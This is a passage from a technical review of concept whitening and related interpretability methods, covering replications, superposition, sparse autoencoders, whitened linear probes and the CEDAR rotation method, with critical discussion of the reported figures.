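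Oguntola and colleagues conclude that a good choice of concepts is important, but unstable training on a small dataset seems at least as likely to explain their result, and they report no repeated runs that would rule it out. Fewer concepts put fewer constraints on the rotation, and the later layers still receive all the other axes, so the information needed for the task should still be there.

For the crystals, the paper argues that concept whitening makes the network more robust. With half of the data, for example, the network with concept whitening reached 84% accuracy and the ordinary network 79%. But the ordinary network had reached 82% with just 1% of the data. More data should not make a network worse, so accuracy probably varies by several points from run to run, and a five-point difference is weak evidence of greater robustness.

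The magnetic network's 82.6% accuracy is also hard to judge without a baseline. Non-magnetic crystals made up 73% to 91% of each stacking type in the paper's results, so a model that always answered "non-magnetic" might do nearly as well.

### Replications and leakage tests

None of these studies repeats the original experiments on Places365, but some are rough replications because they ran ordinary concept whitening on new data. Their results are mixed. On Derm7pt, it lowered the diagnosis AUC by three points, a larger loss than Chen and colleagues found in accuracy on scenes. Chen and colleagues trained for only one extra epoch, which Proietti and colleagues say gave very poor results on molecules. The results on crops were closer to the original findings, since the axes again matched their concepts only in deeper layers. These comparisons may understate how well ordinary concept whitening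 works, because researchers promoting an improved version have little reason to tune the ordinary one carefully.

Some newer work pays more attention to the effects of changing a concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, use a related method that normalises activations and pulls a few labelled examples towards directions chosen in advance. It needs labels for less than 0.1% of the examples per concept. Projecting out a concept can then steer the network's behaviour reversibly. None of the five studies above set an aligned axis to a chosen value in this way.

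None of these studies trained a probe to detect other concepts on an aligned axis, or to detect the axis's own concept elsewhere in the layer. The leakage tests by Mahinpei and colleagues and in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* used handwritten digits and simple synthetic images. The masks for skin lesions and the tree of crops may have made the axes purer, but nobody has measured this.

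The molecules would be a good place to start testing for leakage, because free software can calculate all of their concepts without hand labelling. One probe could be trained to predict a molecule's polar surface area from the heteroatom axis, and another to predict it from the exact number of heteroatoms. If the first probe did better, the axis would contain information besides its concept.

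## Can this work in large pretrained models?

Concept whitening gives each chosen concept its own axis, and a layer cannot have more perpendicular axes than dimensions. The original experiments used three to nine concepts, well within that limit. Large pretrained models, however, appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions, so most features can't have their own axis. Whitening is still useful in these models, but mostly for finding a better direction for a concept, which is a more modest aim than giving an axis a meaning.

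### More features than axes

Suppose a layer has only two axes but must represent airplanes, birds and buses. It can assign them three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, a later layer projects the activations onto that concept's direction and sets negative results to zero.

| Photograph | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Airplane reading | Bird reading | Bus reading |
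|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Airplane and bird | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when each photograph shows one object, but they fail when several objects appear together. Superposition, the storage of more features than dimensions, therefore works best for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found this in small trained networks. When the features were not sparse, the network gave the most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them than it had dimensions, with some interference between them.

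Whitening can't undo this arrangement. If the three single-object photographs are equally common, the two axes already have equal variance and no correlation, so whitening only changes the scale. Concept whitening could then align the axes with airplanes and birds. Before rescaling, the value on the airplane axis would be 0.97 for an airplane, −0.26 for a bird and −0.71 for a bus. This axis detects airplanes perfectly, but its value also differs between birds and buses, and no axis is left for buses.

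The three directions form a tight frame, meaning they cover every direction of the plane equally. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that in toy models that use their full capacity, the features divide into groups that each form a tight frame. If the features in a group are uncorrelated and have equal variance, whitening has nothing to remove within that group.

Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. The chance that two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine beyond $\pm\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/2}$. For $d = 768$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, this is about $2 \times 10^{-15}$, so a layer with 768 dimensions has room for over 30 million directions whose cosines all lie between −0.3 and 0.3. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) states the superposition hypothesis in this form:

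$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i,$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, the $v_i$ are nearly perpendicular directions, far more than $d$ of them, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any one input.

Superposition makes an exactly pure axis unlikely, but the impurity can be small. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with any given axis. If 20 unrelated features are active at strength 1, together they shift an airplane axis by about 0.16, up or down. An airplane at strength 1 would still stand out clearly, but the exact value on the axis would also depend slightly on everything else in the picture.

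### Softmax linear units

In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to make the single neurons of language models easier to interpret by changing the activation function. In *Softmax Linear Units*, they multiplied each value by its share in a softmax:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

This keeps a value that stands out and shrinks values that many neurons share. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3.79, 0, 0, 0), but (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). A feature spread over several neurons loses much of its strength, which should encourage the network to put each feature on one neuron. Human raters who did not know which model a neuron came from found plausible meanings for more neurons in these models than in ordinary ones.

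The new activation function alone made the models worse at predicting text. Adding layer normalisation after it restored the performance. This step subtracts the mean of one example's values and divides by their standard deviation. It turns (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) back into (1, −1, 1, −1), the vector that the activation function had shrunk.

A network could still store features as small values spread over many neurons and let the normalisation enlarge them again. Elhage and colleagues suspected this was happening and acknowledged that their change may have made some features clearer while hiding others more deeply. With concept whitening, a network could similarly bypass the named axes by using the unassigned ones.

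### Sparse autoencoders add dimensions

A sparse autoencoder deals with the counting limit by adding dimensions. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It turns each activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $f$, whose entries (latents) are mostly zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

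Here ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $f$. Top-K autoencoders instead keep only the $k$ largest latents. In the two-axis example, an autoencoder with three latents could use a separate latent for each of airplanes, birds and buses.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as the default way to extract concepts, based on the assumption that a layer is a compressed version of a larger, sparse space of concepts. A sparse autoencoder leaves the model's own axes unchanged, and later layers still use those axes rather than the autoencoder's latents.

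The number of latents with a recognisable meaning depends on the test. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, trained an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on a 1,024-dimensional layer of the image model CLIP. They dropped latents that were active on too many pictures and latents whose activation never exceeded 0.5, because weaker activations had not shown clear concepts. This left 3,103 latents, about 10%. The language model GPT-4o then named each one from the five pictures that activated it most.

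The 10% therefore doesn't directly measure how many latents people can name. Some of the discarded latents may have had a clear meaning, and GPT-4o would have produced a name for almost any five pictures. As a check, Choi and Lim had a second model name the same latents. The two models' names had an average similarity of 0.75, where 1 means identical. But "textured" and "knitted fringe" scored 0.53, so names with different meanings can still score fairly high.

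Even so, 3,103 is three times the number of dimensions in the layer, which fits the idea of superposition. But the latents overlap in meaning, so this doesn't prove that the layer holds 3,103 separate concepts. Commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets each had their own latent, and other latents captured states such as landing and flying. Someone who wanted a single airplane axis would have to decide which of these to combine.

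Latents also differ between training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starts. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five worst-affected models, only about half of all latents had a match in another run. Matches were even rarer among the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the language model. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of these had no match.

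Delisle and Tan trace much of this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in a text. These values can concentrate up to 99.9% of a layer's variance in a single direction, and an autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of latents. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the output, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models, compared with 4% to 39.5% without this change. The share of all latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%, so many latents still depend on the random start.

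### Whitening before training an autoencoder

Whitening may help with massive activations, since it stops a few directions from dominating the rest. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened the activations of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, before training autoencoders on them, and undid the whitening after reconstruction. The table gives averages over autoencoders of different sizes and sparsity levels.

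| Measure (higher is better) | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the best single latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing an unwanted correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Disabling one class without affecting others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

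The improvement in the best single latent is solid because it appeared in both kinds of autoencoder, but that measure tests detection. The last two rows come closer to measuring exclusivity and use, and there whitening helped only the ReLU autoencoders. Sarawatula and Klindt report a gain of 372% for the last row, but the baseline was close to zero, and the whitened ReLU autoencoders still did worse than Top-K autoencoders without whitening.

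Sarawatula and Klindt used PCA whitening, which caused trouble in decorrelated batch normalisation because its axes changed order between mini-batches. They avoided this problem by computing the whitening matrix once and keeping it fixed. PCA and ZCA are also interchangeable here in principle, because the whitened axes don't need to be meaningful and the autoencoder's weights can compensate for any rotation.

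Delisle and Tan also tried whitening on four language models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whose largest direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance, whitening lowered the unexplained share of the remaining variance from 32% to 20%. Removing the largest direction instead worked about as well, also leaving 20% unexplained. In the other three models, whitening changed the unexplained share by less than half a percentage point.

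The similarity arises because Delisle and Tan add a constant to every eigenvalue before dividing, equal to one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. In Qwen, that constant is roughly 300 times the average eigenvalue outside the dominant direction. The procedure therefore shrinks the dominant direction to a normal size but leaves the others almost as uneven as before, which makes it a weak test of full whitening.

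IterNorm would have the opposite problem with such a layer. It divides all eigenvalues by their sum, and in Qwen the 3,583 smaller directions together make up only about 0.12% of that sum. After the usual five steps, the dominant direction would have a variance of 1 and an average one about 0.00002. Bringing the average direction's variance close to 1 would take about 20 steps. A concept whitening layer with five steps would leave nearly everything except the massive activations with almost no variance, unless its designer removed those activations first.

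The problem also occurs in image models. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 96% of the variance in a layer of the image model DINOv2. In a version trained with registers, which are extra positions where the model can store intermediate results, the figure was 4%. That version would be more promising for concept whitening.

### Better directions from whitened probes

A linear probe also finds a direction for a concept, and whitening can change which one. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from a probe that separates two classes with the smallest possible weight vector:

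$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^T x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every example } i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$th eigenvector and $v_k$ is the probe's weight on the whitened version of that direction, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A high-variance direction therefore needs only a small weight to affect the output, even if a lower-variance direction predicts the class better. Whitening removes this advantage by setting every variance $\lambda_k$ to 1.

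Holstege and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data that has a reliable feature, a misleading feature and many noise features. The reliable feature nearly equals the class label. The misleading one agrees with the label in only 90% of the training examples but is five times as large. They derive the weights that the whitened probe approaches as the dataset grows, when there are more noise features than examples. With the values from their simulation, the reliable feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the misleading one about 0.02. Making the misleading feature larger wouldn't change its contribution, because its weight would shrink in proportion.

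They then trained two pretrained networks further for each task and tested probes on the final layer. One task used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which most waterbirds appear in front of water. Whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the combination of bird and background where accuracy was lowest. It also helped with hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender is the misleading cue. It made no significant difference on sentence pairs with negation words as the cue.

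Standardising each dimension separately, as batch normalisation does, was about ten points worse than no preprocessing on the bird photographs. So the gain came from removing correlations rather than rescaling the axes.

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the misleading cue has high variance. If the useful feature has high variance instead, whitening removes a helpful preference for it. The results on sentences suggest that large pretrained models will not automatically benefit from whitening.

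Finding a better probe direction in a whitened layer doesn't give any axis a meaning, because the probe would work equally well after any further rotation of the layer. The direction helps a person read a concept from the model, but in concept whitening, the model's later layers are also supposed to get the concept from its axis.

One step in Holstege and colleagues' proof implies that when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are examples, exact whitening usually puts all the examples at equal distances from one another. Two photographs of the same airplane then end up as far apart as a photograph of an airplane and one of a bed. Because large models have wide layers, whitening them requires either many more examples than dimensions or a correction for the smallest eigenvalues, such as the one Holstege and colleagues apply.

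### An inner product for language models

A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far, $\lambda$, and a vector for the word, $\gamma$. The scores stay the same if one multiplies every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by the inverse of $A^T$. The model's predictions therefore don't determine the ordinary angle between two word vectors.

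Park, Choe and Veitch proposed an inner product that avoids this problem. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains their definitions. A concept such as gender corresponds to the direction from "king" to "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense, as with gender and language, since a word for a king or a queen exists in both English and French. Under the proposed inner product, the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Park and colleagues' concrete example is

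$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^T \Sigma^{-1} \gamma',$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. This equals the ordinary inner product after whitening the vocabulary. The matrix $A$ cancels out:

$$(A\gamma)^T (A \Sigma A^T)^{-1} (A\gamma') = \gamma^T \Sigma^{-1} \gamma'.$$

That is a good reason to measure angles after whitening, but it doesn't select any axes.

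The evidence that separable concepts are perpendicular is also weaker than it first seemed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so we learn little from finding two concepts close to 90 degrees apart.

Park and colleagues later made a more specific prediction for categories. If the vector for "mammal" consists of the vector for "animal" plus something perpendicular to it, then

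$$\cos(v_{\text{animal}},\; v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The survey objects that the comparison with random vectors is close to trivial here, because substituting a random vector for "animal" is bound to give a value far from zero. This criticism is fair, but the prediction itself can still fail, because two unrelated vectors of equal length would give −0.71 instead of the predicted 0.

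### Mathematical concepts

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested this prediction on mathematics, where definitions determine which concept includes which. For example, every abelian group is a group, so "group" is a parent of "abelian group". Gangloff used texts about 32 such structures and two language models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Following Park and colleagues, Gangloff whitened the activations and then fitted a direction for each concept.

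The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for a concept and its parent, and −0.70 for a concept and an unrelated one. If the vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, the expected value is $-\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, so the results correspond to a $\rho$ of 0.08 to 0.10 for parents and 0.02 for unrelated concepts. After whitening, a concept such as "abelian group" was almost as far from its parent, "group", as from an unrelated concept.

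The relationship between parent and child concepts was easy to see without whitening. Gangloff also computed ordinary concept vectors by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for each concept. On a scale where texts about a parent concept score 1 for that parent, texts about its children scored 0.73 to 0.81, and texts about unrelated concepts scored about 0. However, these vectors did not show which of two related concepts was more general, and simple word counts captured the closeness of concepts at least as well as the vectors did.

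Undersampling may explain part of the whitened result. The 32 structures have at most 2,880 texts, while the smaller model's layer has 3,584 dimensions. If Gangloff computed the covariance from those texts alone, exact whitening would have made them all equally distant from one another. Even the full collection of 201 concepts has at most about 18,000 texts, which is not many for so wide a layer. Repeating the experiment with far more texts would show whether whitening separates a concept from its parent or whether the apparent separation comes from having too few texts.

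The models represented which concepts include which others. A probe on statements such as "x is a group" distinguished true statements from near misses with an AUC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger. Directions from questions such as "Is x a group?", read at the word naming the object, separated members from non-members. Their AUC on questions about new objects was 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for ordinary concept vectors. For these concepts, changing the examples and the position read in the text helped far more than whitening did.

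Gangloff also tested whether adding a concept's vector during generation makes a model write about that concept. For mathematics, the effect was weak and occurred only at moderate strengths; at higher strengths, the text became incoherent. When the text was already about a related concept, adding the vector raised the frequency of the concept's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words. On unrelated questions, the name hardly ever appeared. A direction that detects a concept may therefore be of little use for making a model write about it.

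### Rotating a frozen model

CEDAR comes closer to concept whitening because it tries to make the axes themselves meaningful. Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, take the 768 numbers with which CLIP represents a picture and leave CLIP unchanged. They subtract the mean and learn an orthogonal matrix $U$ that makes the result as sparse as possible:

$$\min_U \; E\,\big\lVert z - \mu - U^T\, \Pi_k\big(U(z - \mu)\big) \big\rVert_1.$$

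Here $z$ is the original vector, $\mu$ is the mean, and $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Training starts by keeping all 768 values and gradually reduces $k$ to 10. No step uses concept labels or whitening. Each trained axis is named after the word whose CLIP vector is closest to it in direction.

Unlike whitening alone, sparsity selects a rotation, but it may be the wrong one. On the original stripes and red axes, all four kinds of picture have two nonzero values. After the 45-degree turn, each has only one. If the method could keep only one value per picture, it would select the turned axes, each of which mixes stripes with red. The method should do better when most concepts are absent from most pictures, because the axes for individual concepts are then also the sparse ones.

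Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR's axes with sparse autoencoders that had 6,144 latents. To leave 25% of the variance unexplained, CEDAR needed 11.5 active values per picture and the best autoencoder needed 4.2. At 35%, CEDAR needed 2.7 and the best autoencoder needed 1.6. CEDAR's results are respectable given that it used an eighth as many dimensions.

They conclude that much of the apparent mixing of concepts comes from badly chosen axes rather than too few dimensions. The results support this only for a rough description of a picture, because these comparisons leave out a quarter or more of the variance. A rotation still provides only 768 axes, and Zhou and Gerych point out that it cannot reduce the overlap between concept directions.

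In a study with 23 participants and eight pictures, people preferred lists of five CEDAR concepts to lists from one type of sparse autoencoder. When 22 participants chose the relevant words from a mixed list, they also selected CEDAR's more often. For a picture of a dog, CEDAR listed "dog", "husky" and "wolf", while the autoencoder's list included "marley" and "petrol". These results are encouraging, but the studies were small. They tested whether the names suit a picture and did not check whether an axis responds only to what its name describes.

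The names can be misleading in other ways. The top pictures on the axis named "lure" show caught fish and people fishing, so "fishing" would be a better description. The method also keeps strongly negative values, but the name doesn't explain what a strongly negative value on the "lure" axis means. The method names every axis after the nearest word, even when that word is distant.

Kubaty and colleagues suggest using text during training to improve the match between axes and concepts. That would make CEDAR more like concept whitening, but with words instead of example images.
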